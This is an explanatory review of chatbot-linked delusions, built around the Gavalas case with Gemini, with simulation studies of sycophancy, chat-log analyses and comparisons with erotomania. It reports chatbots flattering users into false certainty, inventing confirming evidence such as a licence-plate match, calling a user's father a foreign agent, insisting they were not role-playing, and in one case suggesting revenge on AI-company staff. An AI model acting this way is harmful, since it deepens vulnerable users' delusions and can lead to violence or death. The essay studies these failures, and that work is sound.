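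4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Because 60% is one and a half times 40%, each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. One report of danger raises her belief from 50% to 60%, a second raises it to 69%, and twelve in a row raise it above 99%. The researchers count this as a "catastrophic" delusional spiral because someone that confident might cancel a vaccination.

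A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief by supporting whatever she said last, even though it has no goal of convincing her of anything. As she becomes surer that vaccines are dangerous, for example, she says so more often and the bot agrees more often, which can make her surer still.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, running 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare and came from an unlucky run of misleading news. They were significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. At 100%, half the users became convinced of the falsehood and half became just as convinced of the truth, in both cases because the bot had reinforced whichever opinion the user leaned toward early on.

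False information alone could have caused some of this, so the researchers also tested a bot that invented facts at random. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level, because its inventions did not depend on what the user had just said. The difference shows that sycophancy does cause spirals in the simulation.

Chandra and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that 50% to 70% of real chatbots' replies may be sycophantic. They take this range from SycEval, the same test in which models dropped a correct answer 14.66% of the time. The 50% to 70% range also counts cases where the user talked the model out of a wrong answer and into the right one. Both the range and the 14.66% figure are above 10%, the rate at which the simulated users were already at greater risk.

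The researchers describe their user as ideal and treat her as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This seems too strong, because she reasons perfectly but from a false belief about the bot. A stubborn person who ignores whatever chatbots say would resist better.

### Would accurate chatbots or warnings help?

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a sycophantic bot from making things up would protect users. The bot could report only real facts, but could choose which ones. Fewer users spiralled, but the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot, even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

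In the model, an impartial bot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. A bot that selects for misleading facts has two facts to choose from, and at least one of them is misleading 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Once the user leans toward the false belief, such a bot can therefore keep pushing her further using only true statements.

The researchers also tested a user who had been warned that the bot might be flattering her. She didn't know how often it did so, so she had to estimate this from its replies while also working out the truth. When the bot flattered her most of the time, she usually noticed and stopped trusting it, and her belief stayed near 50%. She was more at risk from a bot that flattered her only sometimes. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial bot, probably because much of what it told her was worth believing.

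Combining the two remedies, warning users and limiting the bot to real facts, did not remove the risk. Spirals were again rarer than among unwarned users, but once 20% of replies were sycophantic, they were more common than with an impartial bot. The bot that could report only real facts misled warned users more than the one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because a bot that selects true facts shows fewer signs of flattery.

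They compare this to a known result in economics. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the flagged people are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though he knows exactly how the test works.

The warning still greatly reduces the risk. Suppose a user starts out 50% sure of a false claim, reasons correctly and has an accurate idea of how sycophantic bots might be. Averaged over the possible levels of sycophancy, the mathematical limit on her chance of becoming 99% sure of the claim is about one in 99. For unwarned users, the rate was as high as one in two. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a small risk matters when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,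 "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

Real people may not use a warning as well as the simulated user does. The researchers point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them. In other studies they cite, some people who noticed flattery became sceptical, while others did not mind it. One participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

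### Starting from a far-fetched idea

The 50% starting point suits a question such as whether a business idea is good, but hardly anyone starts out thinking it 50% likely that a chatbot is his captive wife. Chandra and colleagues report that a more sceptical starting point makes spirals rarer in every version of the simulation but doesn't change the pattern.

Under these rules, if the bot always flatters, a user who starts out thinking the strange idea is 50% likely to be true ends up deluded half the time. A user who starts at 20% ends up deluded only about 1% of the time, and one who starts at 10% does so less than 0.1% of the time. A sceptical user seldom voices the strange idea, so the bot spends most of the conversation agreeing with her scepticism.

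The man in the earlier example went from 1% to 91% because he raised the unlikely idea every time. The simulation explains well how a suspicion can become a certainty, but not why someone would keep returning to an idea he thinks is almost certainly false. People often return to ideas that excite or frighten them, whether or not they believe them. Gavalas was discussing AI sentience with Gemini early on, and his attachment to the chatbot may have given him a reason to keep asking.

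### How the chatbot changes too

The simulated bot follows the same strategy in every round, whereas a real chatbot's replies shift during a conversation because each one builds on the earlier text.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) centres its theory, "bidirectional belief amplification", on a feedback loop between user and chatbot. For example, a man who suspects his colleagues of plotting against him might write this into the chat. The chatbot takes the suspicion as its starting point, and its fluent, confident reply looks to him like an outside opinion. He becomes surer and writes something more suspicious, which the next reply builds on.

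The user's part in the feedback loop requires only common habits of mind. People give more weight to evidence for what they already think (confirmation bias), and they tend to reason toward conclusions they find comforting. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest danger among people with mental-health problems, but think the same process probably affects other users in subtler ways.

The theory's name comes from folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot presumably believes nothing. In the classic condition, a dominant partner also passes on a ready-made delusion. Augustin and colleagues say that chatbot cases have no such partner, and that the user and chatbot form the belief together as they talk.

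To test the theory, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations of ten turns. Each conversation began with the user worrying that his team had deliberately left him out of a lunch. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user predicted more paranoid replies (a coefficient of 0.45), which in turn predicted more paranoia in the user's next message (0.37). Both coefficients are adjusted for how paranoid each side had already been.

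The researchers accept that the result is weak evidence about people because no person took part. They also told the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia, so they built in part of the effect. But two of the researchers report similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also found signs that, in 19 users' real chats, the user and chatbot amplified each other, with the chatbot's influence lasting longer than the user's.

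Other researchers have tested some of the links separately. Augustin and colleagues cite most of this work:

- Rathje and colleagues have preliminary evidence that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their beliefs and strengthen confirmation bias.
- Dubois and colleagues found that models are more sycophantic when users sound certain and write in the first person. "I'm sure my father is lying to me" would therefore tend to get more agreement than "Could my father be lying?"
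- Glickman and Sharot found that small errors of judgement grew as people and an AI system influenced each other, and that this effect was larger than between people. The system was not a chatbot.

Nobody has shown the whole loop producing a delusion in a healthy person. Trying to cause one in an experiment would be unethical, so the evidence that the loop can do this will probably always be indirect.

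### More than agreement

Agreement alone does not explain much of what Gemini wrote. In the published messages, Gavalas does not suggest that a humanoid robot is arriving by air, so Gemini seems to have introduced that idea. Augustin and colleagues' June 2026 review offers a better explanation than sycophancy alone. It describes an "amplification spiral", a term taken from people who have been through one, in which sycophancy combines with two other chatbot behaviours.

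They call one of these linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's style and wording. In studies they cite, chatbots adapted to the user's writing almost immediately, while users drifted more slowly towards the chatbot's. This may build trust, as a shared way of speaking does between people. In their example from the Gavalas log, he panicked because he could not reach Xia, and Gemini, whose replies were usually long, answered in short sentences such as "I am right here." But most people would also use short sentences to calm someone down, so this exchange is weak evidence of alignment.

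The other behaviour is "hyperpersonalized generation", in which the chatbot creates new material from the user's life and ideas. Augustin and colleagues describe the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, an American who killed his mother and himself in 2025. He had asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and it reported finding references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Those details tied the receipt to people he knew, which goes further than agreeing that it looked odd.

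These three behaviours can occur separately. For example, a chatbot could match a user's style perfectly while telling him that he is wrong. There is some evidence for each behaviour, but the claim that they combine to produce delusions is a hypothesis, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that sycophancy does the most harm.

### Evidence that seems to come from outside

According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK quotes it, when Gavalas sent Gemini a photo of a number plate, it replied "Plate received. Running it now" and invented a match. The invented match made his own suspicion look as if an official record had confirmed it.

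Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, offers a philosophical account of why this can be so convincing, based on the theory of distributed cognition. The theory holds that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools a person uses. In the standard example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. On this view, the notebook is part of his memory. Osler argues that a delusion can likewise spread across a person and a chatbot.

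Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also seems like another person, and people routinely use others to check what is real. Osler, who has tinnitus, asks her partner whether he can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot appears to offer the same check, but it usually takes the user's account as given. If a woman asks Claude how to recover an inheritance her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, Osler writes, it will suggest talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. It cannot find out whether the inheritance exists. Better fact-checking would not solve this, because much of what people tell chatbots about their lives is not written down anywhere else.

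Osler thinks most of her conclusions hold even if a delusion is never literally spread across a person and a machine. Her claim that it matters whether a chatbot seems like a person is easier to test, and an experiment that Dohnány and colleagues cite counts somewhat against it. On general-knowledge questions, the intelligence people attributed to a chatbot predicted its influence on their beliefs better than the consciousness they attributed to it. The experiment didn't involve anything like a marriage, though, so the result may not apply to Gavalas.

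The storage centre near Miami's airport existed, and the family's lawyer thinks this strengthened Gavalas's belief. By Bayes' rule, it should have done so only slightly, because even a false story about the robot would probably have named a real building. Language models learn many real addresses from their training text.

The truck's absence was much better evidence, because it would have been surprising if the robot was real. Once Gemini blamed federal agents, the absence was unsurprising whether or not the robot was real, so someone who already believed in the agents would have had little reason to change his mind. Nobody knows whether Gavalas reasoned this way, but he went back to the storage centre on 1 October.

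When Gavalas suggested that they were role-playing, Gemini denied it and allegedly called his question a "classic dissociation response", TIME reported. A purely sycophantic chatbot should have agreed with him. The denial makes more sense as a continuation of the story, in which Gemini was playing a conscious wife who would deny being fictional. The complaint alleges that Google designed Gemini to "never break character", according to Fortune (2026), but this could happen even without such a design.

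The bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation never comments on the user's own reasoning, so the simulation may understate this danger. A warned user protects herself by noticing that something is wrong with the conversation. If she took her suspicion as a sign of a problem in her own mind, the warning would protect her much less. Gemini's reply is one of the best-documented moments in the case, but its effect on Gavalas is an inference.

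Other people are the main source of evidence outside a chatbot's control. Gemini allegedly claimed that Gavalas's father, Joel, was a foreign agent. Anyone who believed this would expect Joel to deny the story whether or not it was true, so his denial would not count as evidence against it. All these theories predict that a false belief grows more easily when nobody outside the chat can challenge it.

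It is less clear that the accusation made a difference in this case. No published message shows whether Jonathan believed it. He had told his father, Joel, so little that Joel was already not much of a check on his beliefs.

Psychiatrists have long known that many people with delusions do not act on them. Osler quotes Eugen Bleuler, who observed early in the 20th century that none of the patients who thought they were generals ever tried to behave like one. She suggests that a chatbot may help turn belief into action by making a private idea feel shared.

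Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with a companion chatbot called Sarai, which told him he was well trained. Doctors later judged that he was psychotic. Gavalas also acted on his beliefs, and Gemini gave him an address to go to. Osler describes her idea as speculative. Another problem is that people who do nothing about their delusions seldom reach the courts or the newspapers, so the known chatbot cases would include many people who acted on theirs even if her idea were wrong.

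### Memory and voice

The main published accounts do not establish whether Gavalas used the feature that let Gemini draw on past conversations. Dohnány and colleagues count stored memories among the inputs that shape each reply, along with the current conversation and the company's instructions.

Such a feature can carry a story over into a new chat, where the user could mistake his own earlier words for independent confirmation. Osler imagines a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York, and the chatbot adds a museum that doesn't exist. If it also generated a picture of him standing inside the museum, he might come to remember visiting it.

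Brooks's case suggests that starting a new conversation can help a great deal. Gemini, which had seen none of his conversation with ChatGPT, dismissed his supposed discovery. A few months later, with weeks of Gavalas's story to build on, it sent Gavalas to meet a nonexistent truck. The comparison is rough, because the two men asked about very different things and may have used different versions of the model. A single very long chat could also sustain a story like Gavalas's without any memory feature.

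Talking to a chatbot by voice could plausibly help lead someone into a false belief, but the evidence is thin. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that Gemini could read Jonathan's emotions and answer "in a pretty human way", which "blurred the line", according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. Researchers in Germany and Denmark have proposed a similar idea, Jargon reported. She also noted that, according to Google, people have longer conversations with Gemini when they use voice, which would give any feedback loop more chances to run.

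There is no direct evidence that voice is more harmful than text. In a four-week randomized trial, people who used a chatbot by voice did not become significantly lonelier than those who used text. If anything, the text users ended up slightly more dependent on it. The trial did not measure delusions, so it cannot rule out an effect on someone like Gavalas. His startled reaction on the first night shows that the voice made an impression on him, but not that he would have been safe with text.

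### Why are most users unaffected?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to agreeable chatbots, and very few are known to have become deluded. Augustin and colleagues concede that their spiral describes a process and cannot by itself explain why only a minority are affected. They cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which severe distortion of reality occurred in fewer than one in a thousand, though it was much more common in conversations about personal life and relationships. These are rates per conversation, and since some people have hundreds of conversations a year, the rate per person could be much higher.

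Delusions are rare, roughly as the Bayesian simulation would predict, at least for far-fetched ideas. Most people don't keep raising such an idea, and many presumably discount a chatbot's praise as they would a salesman's.

Real users also have other sources of evidence. If the man who reached 91% after ten messages tells a friend, and gives her disbelief as much weight as all ten messages together, his confidence falls back to 1%. The simulated user has no one else to talk to and never stops chatting. Someone who chats alone through the night is closer to the simulated user's situation than most users are.

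Chance may matter as well. Simulated users who started out identical and talked to identical bots became certain of opposite things because different opinions happened to come up early. In real life, an odd reply on a bad night might make a similar difference. So if one person becomes deluded and another does not, the first did not necessarily have a hidden illness.

The objection still has some force, because a theory that allows for vulnerability, isolation and luck can fit almost any outcome. The Gavalas case is consistent with all of these accounts but does little to confirm them. A better test would be to predict who will develop false beliefs. For instance, researchers could follow people who use the same chatbot for the same number of hours and see whether those who discuss their ideas with nobody else become more certain of false ones. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

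## What part does romantic attachment play?

A feedback loop between user and chatbot could build up almost any belief, including one about mathematics or a dead brother. Jonathan Gavalas's beliefs centred on a marriage, so his love for Gemini may have mattered apart from this loop. Loving a chatbot is different from believing that it is conscious and loves you back, and holding that belief is different from acting on it.

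Gavalas loved Gemini, believed that it loved him, and acted on that belief when he drove to Doral to find his wife a body.

Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, also acted on a romantic belief. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she went to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer called Aven, who never came. The article presents this as a delusion linked to ChatGPT. Small expected to meet a person, so a romantic delusion can grow out of chatbot use even when the user is not in love with the chatbot.

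### Erotomania and a partner that declares love

Erotomania is the delusion of being loved by another person, usually someone of higher status. The French psychiatrist Gatian de Clérambault described its main features in 1921. *De Clérambault's syndrome revisited* (Valadas and Bravo, 2020) lists them: the patient has had very little contact with the supposed lover, believes that the lover fell in love first, and treats every rejection as further proof of love. The patient's hope can later turn into resentment, and the delusion of love can become one of persecution.

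In one case report, a 55-year-old Portuguese man decided that a married woman at his local coffee house loved him because of how she looked at him. When she rejected him, he blamed the café's owner, who he thought was jealous. Four years later he became convinced that another married customer loved him. When she turned down a date, he concluded that she was ashamed to admit her feelings in front of her colleagues. He then came to believe that she had bewitched him, and threatened her with a knife.

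Gavalas partly fits this description. When Gemini wrote that it could not feel love as a human does, he insisted that it loved him, as a patient with erotomania might. But he had exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, and it had called him its husband, so he did not need to search for hidden signs of love. *I tweet, therefore I am*, a systematic review, found five papers describing seven patients whose erotomania involved social media. In four of the papers, the patients tended to read hidden meanings into the other person's posts.

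The belief that the other party made the first move is normally part of the delusion, but it may have been true for Gavalas. The complaint alleges that Gemini began writing as a lover without being asked. Gemini did tell him it loved him, but he mistakenly believed the words came from a real wife.

Victims of romance fraud are a closer comparison, because they too receive real declarations of love from someone who does not exist. *Induced erotomania by online romance fraud* (Alotti, Osvath and colleagues, 2024) describes a 70-year-old Hungarian woman who thought she was in a relationship with a world-famous musician in his thirties. A fraudster using the musician's picture praised her, had a "secretary" arrange a phone call in which he professed his love, and then asked for money. Her husband warned her that it was dangerous and went to the police. She accused him of standing in the way of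 the relationship and attempted suicide.

She had no earlier psychotic symptoms, but she had been treated for depression for years and had mild cognitive impairment. She held on to the belief even when her doctors set out the facts. After four weeks of medication and therapy, she partly accepted that it was a fraud. Anyone might fall for a skilled fraudster, so her doctors' diagnosis of a delusion depended on how she responded to the evidence.

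Gavalas never had a comparable test. Gemini sometimes reminded him that it was a language model, but it also told him that they were not role-playing. No published account describes a relative, friend or doctor showing him that the marriage was false. Erotomania is a reasonable description of what he believed, but nobody can know how firmly he would have held the belief if other people had kept correcting him.

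*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) uses a broader category, "erotomanic and attachment delusions", as one of four themes in cases reported mainly by the press. This category could lead clinicians to treat strong affection for a chatbot as a symptom in itself.

### The 19 chat logs

The most detailed evidence on romance in delusional conversations comes from a March 2026 study by Moore and colleagues. They collected chat logs from 19 people through an online survey and the Human Line Project, the support group behind the survey of 185 reports. Only four participants, three men and one woman aged 30 to 55, gave their age and sex. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about Gemini.

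The 391,562 messages came from 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two participants supplied almost half of all the messages.

To label the messages, the researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, later cut to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, relationships, delusional content, mental health and the risk of harm. The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code applied to each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. Most codes counted as present at 7 or higher, but the codes for harm required at least a 9.

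The table shows the results for love, friendship and sentience. Each percentage is an average across participants, so people with very long logs don't count more than the others.

| What the message contains | Average share of that side's messages | Participants with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 of 19 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 19 of 19 |
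| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 of 19 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 of 19 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 10.8% | 18 of 19 |
| User expresses friendship | 21.6% | 19 of 19 |

Moore and colleagues' summaries list romantic attachment as a main theme for only three participants, although at least two others had expressed love for the chatbot or engaged in sexual role play with it. The researchers also report that all 19 logs contained at least one romantic message. That figure overstates how central romance was, because one flirtatious remark in a log of 20,000 messages means little and may be a labelling error.

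Romantic messages from chatbots were also concentrated among the heaviest users. Chatbots sent 45,086 of them, or 11.5% of all messages from both sides. If chatbots wrote half of the messages, about 23% of theirs were romantic. The average across participants, which counts each person equally regardless of log size, was much lower, at 9.1%.

The labels are more reliable for some codes than for others. In a test sample, human readers agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 messages it labelled as sentience claims by a chatbot, and on 11 of the 12 it labelled as romantic. They agreed on only one of the six it labelled as friendly messages from a chatbot, so there is little reason to trust that row of the table.

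Romantic messages and claims of sentience tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The second figure is partly due to the definitions, which count a chatbot's "I love you" as both romantic and a sentience claim because it implies that the chatbot has feelings.

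Users were less than half as likely as usual to express a delusion soon after a romantic message. This fits the idea that affection and delusion are separate, but the result arises partly because the coding rules don't count sexual role play as a delusion unless the user clearly states a false belief.

Some of the individual stories resemble the Gavalas case more closely than the averages do:

- A user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play one of the characters, and developed romantic feelings for it after it produced love letters.
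- Another user started by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.
- A man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he bring her back first and take revenge afterwards.

Many participants feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and Moore and colleagues thought this fear appeared to fuel delusions about AI developers. Love may therefore help explain why a romantic delusion comes to include enemies, since someone who believes his wife lives inside a company's computers has reason to fear the company. In Gemini's story, Google's chief executive was also an enemy.

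### Does romance make conversations longer?

Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, tended to come from conversations with more than twice as many messages still to go. For a chatbot's sentience claims, the remaining conversation was at least 50% longer. Moore and colleagues estimated this separately for each code with a regression:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

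The number b is how much longer a conversation continues after a message with the code than after messages at the same relative point in other conversations. Suppose a romantic message comes halfway through a 200-message conversation, and an ordinary message comes halfway through a 100-message one. The romantic message has 100 messages after it and the ordinary one has 50, so romance appears to double the remaining length. But the first conversation was twice as long overall, and might have been just as long without the romance.

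The regression therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but it doesn't establish which came first. Romance could keep people talking. Long conversations could give romance more time to develop, or wear down the chatbot's safeguards, as the researchers suggest. A third factor could also explain both. For example, a lonely man who can't sleep may chat all night and also be more inclined to fall in love.

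The formula also has no term for the individual user, so a few participants who were both romantic and talkative could produce the link even if romance never lengthened anyone's conversations. The researchers allowed for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated the margin of error, but this does not correct for differences between people.

Comparing romantic and unromantic conversations by the same user would help, but an experiment would be better. Researchers could randomly assign willing adults to a chatbot that accepts romance or one that politely declines it, then see who keeps talking. Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. That wording is about right until somebody runs such an experiment.

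### Jaswant Singh Chail

The best-documented earlier case of a man with an AI "girlfriend" who set out armed is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. He had created the girlfriend, Sarai, on Replika, a companionship app. Osler writes that Sarai assured him his plan could work. He received nine years in prison with a further five on licence (Lee, 2023, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*).

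But Sarai did not give him the idea. According to the Slough Observer, the judge found that Chail had decided to kill the Queen, bought equipment and done research before he became mentally unwell. He had also applied to the Grenadier Guards, hoping to get close to the royal family. He joined Replika only in early December, about three weeks before the break-in.

Chail's hallucinations began even earlier. A psychiatrist, Dr Brown, told the court that Chail had first met "apparitions" in childhood and that they returned during the Covid lockdown, The Independent reported. Sarai joined three voices he already heard. He thought the chatbot was a channel to a spiritual Sarai, so he believed the Sarai he loved existed outside the app.

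Gavalas had no known hallucinations and no known plan to hurt anyone before he used Gemini, and Gemini's messages supplied the target and the address. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot contributed to his actions than to Chail's. However, doctors could examine Chail, and police could reconstruct what he had done beforehand. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of Gavalas's life before August 2025.

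The judge found that by the time of the break-in, Chail believed he would be reunited with Sarai when he died. Gavalas similarly came to believe that he could join his wife by leaving his body. In both cases the attachment made death look like a way to be together, a danger that a delusion about mathematics would not usually carry.

The judge in *R v Chail* began the sentencing remarks by noting conflicting psychiatric evidence on a number of topics (Hilliard, 2023), even though the psychiatrists had a living defendant to assess. Any confident diagnosis of Gavalas from press reports therefore deserves some suspicion.

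### A user who knew it was software

A woman known as Ayrin fell in love with a persona she had created in ChatGPT. She told The New York Times that she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were real. She paid $200 a month for her account, close to the $250 Gavalas paid, so the two cases do not differ much in devotion or spending.

By the end of March 2025 she was barely using ChatGPT. According to FlowingData's summary of the newspaper's follow-up, an update had made it too agreeable for her, and she wanted it to push back when she was wrong. She had also made new friends and developed feelings for a man who had an AI partner too, and she told her husband she wanted a divorce.

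Ayrin could compare the chatbot with other people and find it lacking. She could also talk openly about her AI partner with people who understood the appeal, whereas Gavalas told his father very little. Her story shows that someone can love a chatbot intensely for months without becoming deluded, though it doesn't show that such attachments are harmless, since her marriage was ending.

### How common is romantic chatbot use?

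Most surveys measure companionship, which is much broader than romance. Moore and colleagues cite one in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", a category that includes emotional support and advice. Neither figure measures how many people are in love with a chatbot.

*Counterfeit Connections* (2025), from Brigham Young University, found that about one in five American adults had chatted with an AI system designed to simulate a romantic partner. Many presumably tried it only out of curiosity. Adults who had used these systems reported more depression on average, but unhappy people may be more likely to look for an AI partner.

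There is also evidence of benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They measured this effect over minutes and days. In the four-week trial of 981 people that compared voice with text, participants who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. Because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, loneliness may have led to the heavy use. A chatbot could also ease loneliness in the short term but leave the user with fewer friends over time.

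Few people seem to plan a romantic relationship with a chatbot. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) analysed about 1,500 posts from an online forum for people with AI partners. About 10% described falling into the relationship by accident, often while using the chatbot for something practical, and fewer than 7% described looking for one. Roughly a quarter described a clear benefit to their lives, while about 10% mentioned emotional dependence. The sample probably overstates how common the benefits are, because people who enjoy having an AI partner are more likely to join such a forum.

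If one in five American adults has tried a romantic chatbot, around 50 million people have done so, and very few of them are known to have become deluded. Chatbot-linked delusions can also develop without romance, and few of the reports in the Human Line Project survey mentioned it. Romantic attachment to a chatbot is therefore a poor predictor of delusion.

### Cause, early sign or content?

In the earliest exchanges that The Wall Street Journal described, Gavalas was looking for comfort over his marriage. That is ordinary during a separation, and it can explain the attachment without assuming any illness.

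The attachment may still have been an early sign of mania or psychosis. Sudden, intense love can be part of mania, and someone who is becoming psychotic may withdraw from people and turn to a chatbot. But a clinician would want to see other changes alongside it, such as less sleep or unusual energy, and neither appears in the public record. On present evidence, this is the weakest of the three explanations.

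There is much better evidence that love became the content of his delusion. The captive wife was the reason for the missions, and the federal agents were a threat partly because they kept the couple apart. In theory, an illness that would have developed anyway could have taken the romance as its theme, just as it might have taken religion in a man who spent his evenings reading scripture.

Love probably also helped the delusion grow by giving Gavalas a reason to return to Gemini every day and to hope that the story was true. When the truck failed to arrive, giving up the belief would have meant losing a second wife in the same year as the first, a loss that a man with no attachment to Gemini would not have faced. No published message proves that he reasoned this way, but people generally find it harder to accept evidence when doing so would mean losing something they love.

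Gavalas most likely sought comfort, became attached, and then came to believe in a wife who needed rescuing. The newspaper's account complicates this slightly, because he and Gemini were discussing AI sentience before he named it Xia. If the missing chats from early August show that he believed Gemini was conscious before he felt anything for it, the attachment would look more like a result of the false belief than a cause.

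## Why did warnings and crisis referrals not stop it?

Gemini interrupted its love story with Gavalas more often than the lawsuit might suggest. Daily Citizen reports that The Wall Street Journal's analysis of the chat log found Gemini tried to bring him back to reality at least 12 times and referred him to a crisis hotline seven times. None of these messages stopped the love story for long.

### Reminders, referrals and flags

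Google says Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a hotline "many times". The family's complaint, however, alleges that Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint also alleges that Google took no action when he sent Gemini pictures of knives and a tearful video declaring his love for it.

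All of this can be true because the figures count different things. Crisis referrals and reality reminders, in which Gemini wrote that it was an AI or that the story was fictional, are text in the chat. A flag is a label that software attaches to a message or an account. The user may never learn of it, and the company can let the conversation continue even after repeated flags.

The log is also very long, at 4,732 messages. If Gemini wrote half of them, about one in 200 of its messages tried to bring Gavalas back to reality, and about one in 340 mentioned a hotline. Seven referrals in under six weeks is a lot for one person, but in nearly all its other messages Gemini was playing his wife or helping him with ordinary tasks.

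AI Law Wiki describes the 38 flags as "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence, and Gemini is unlikely to have offered a hotline seven times if nothing had picked up the danger. *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human ever intervened. The first allegation makes sense only if "detection" means a system that does more than label a message, for example by locking the account or alerting staff.

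The claim that no human intervened may well be right, but the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

The main published reports don't give the date of each flag or what triggered it. Thirty-eight flags in five weeks is about one a day, but if most came in the last four days, staff would have had little time to act. Thirty-eight flags would also be a weak warning if thousands of novelists and gamers collect as many. Google should be able to tell from its internal records when and why each flag was raised, and how many other users have as many.

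### Did one referral come after his death?

In a summary of the newspaper's analysis, Daily Citizen reports that one of the seven hotline messages "evidently" arrived after Gavalas had died, and that Gemini's last message to him recommended a crisis line. Jargon's original article does not include the detail, though it describes a couple of referrals in the final conversation before it stopped abruptly.

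The report is plausible but unconfirmed. A chatbot normally writes only in reply to its user, so the message probably answered something Gavalas had sent shortly before. No exact time of death appears to be public, so the report is presumably based on when he stopped writing. If the report is correct, he could have read at most six of the seven referrals.

### Why the story resumed

The log begins on 25 August with Gemini writing that it was an AI and had no emotions, according to Daily Citizen. Four days later, it wrote that it felt Gavalas's love and returned it. The complaint places the start of the romance in mid-August, before the log begins. One possible explanation for the reminder is that Gavalas had opened a new chat on the 25th, so the model had little of the earlier story to continue.

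*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how eight leading models respond to users who become attached to them, describes how a chatbot can drift into a relationship that it would have refused at the beginning. The user expresses a little affection or dependence, and the chatbot accepts it. The user then goes slightly further, building on what the chatbot has already accepted, and the pattern continues.

By September, Gavalas and Gemini had a long history of messages written as husband and wife, and one disclaimer had little weight against it, especially if Gavalas objected. When he protested that of course Gemini loved him, it replied, "You're right. This isn't a question. You're my husband, and I am your wife." Daily Citizen reports that he brought it back into character at least four times in the last four hours of his life.

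These reversals may have made the reminders less convincing each time. Gavalas could learn from them that a reminder would go away if he protested. He could also explain the reminders through the story, in which Gemini was a conscious being held captive by Google. A captive might well have to deny being conscious, so a denial would be weak evidence to anyone who already believed the story. No published message shows that he reasoned this way. In the exchange about love, he wrote that he had taught Gemini to live and love, as if his wife had forgotten something and needed reassurance.

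A chatbot may also treat a deluded user's messages as fiction and continue the plot, because fiction and sincere belief can look identical in a chat. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of this in Qwen3.5-397B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. In that reasoning, the model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive.

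This evidence comes from a different model, but it suggests why a reminder that "this is role play" might not help. The user may ignore the reminder, and it may even lead the model to continue the story, since acknowledged fiction seems harmless.

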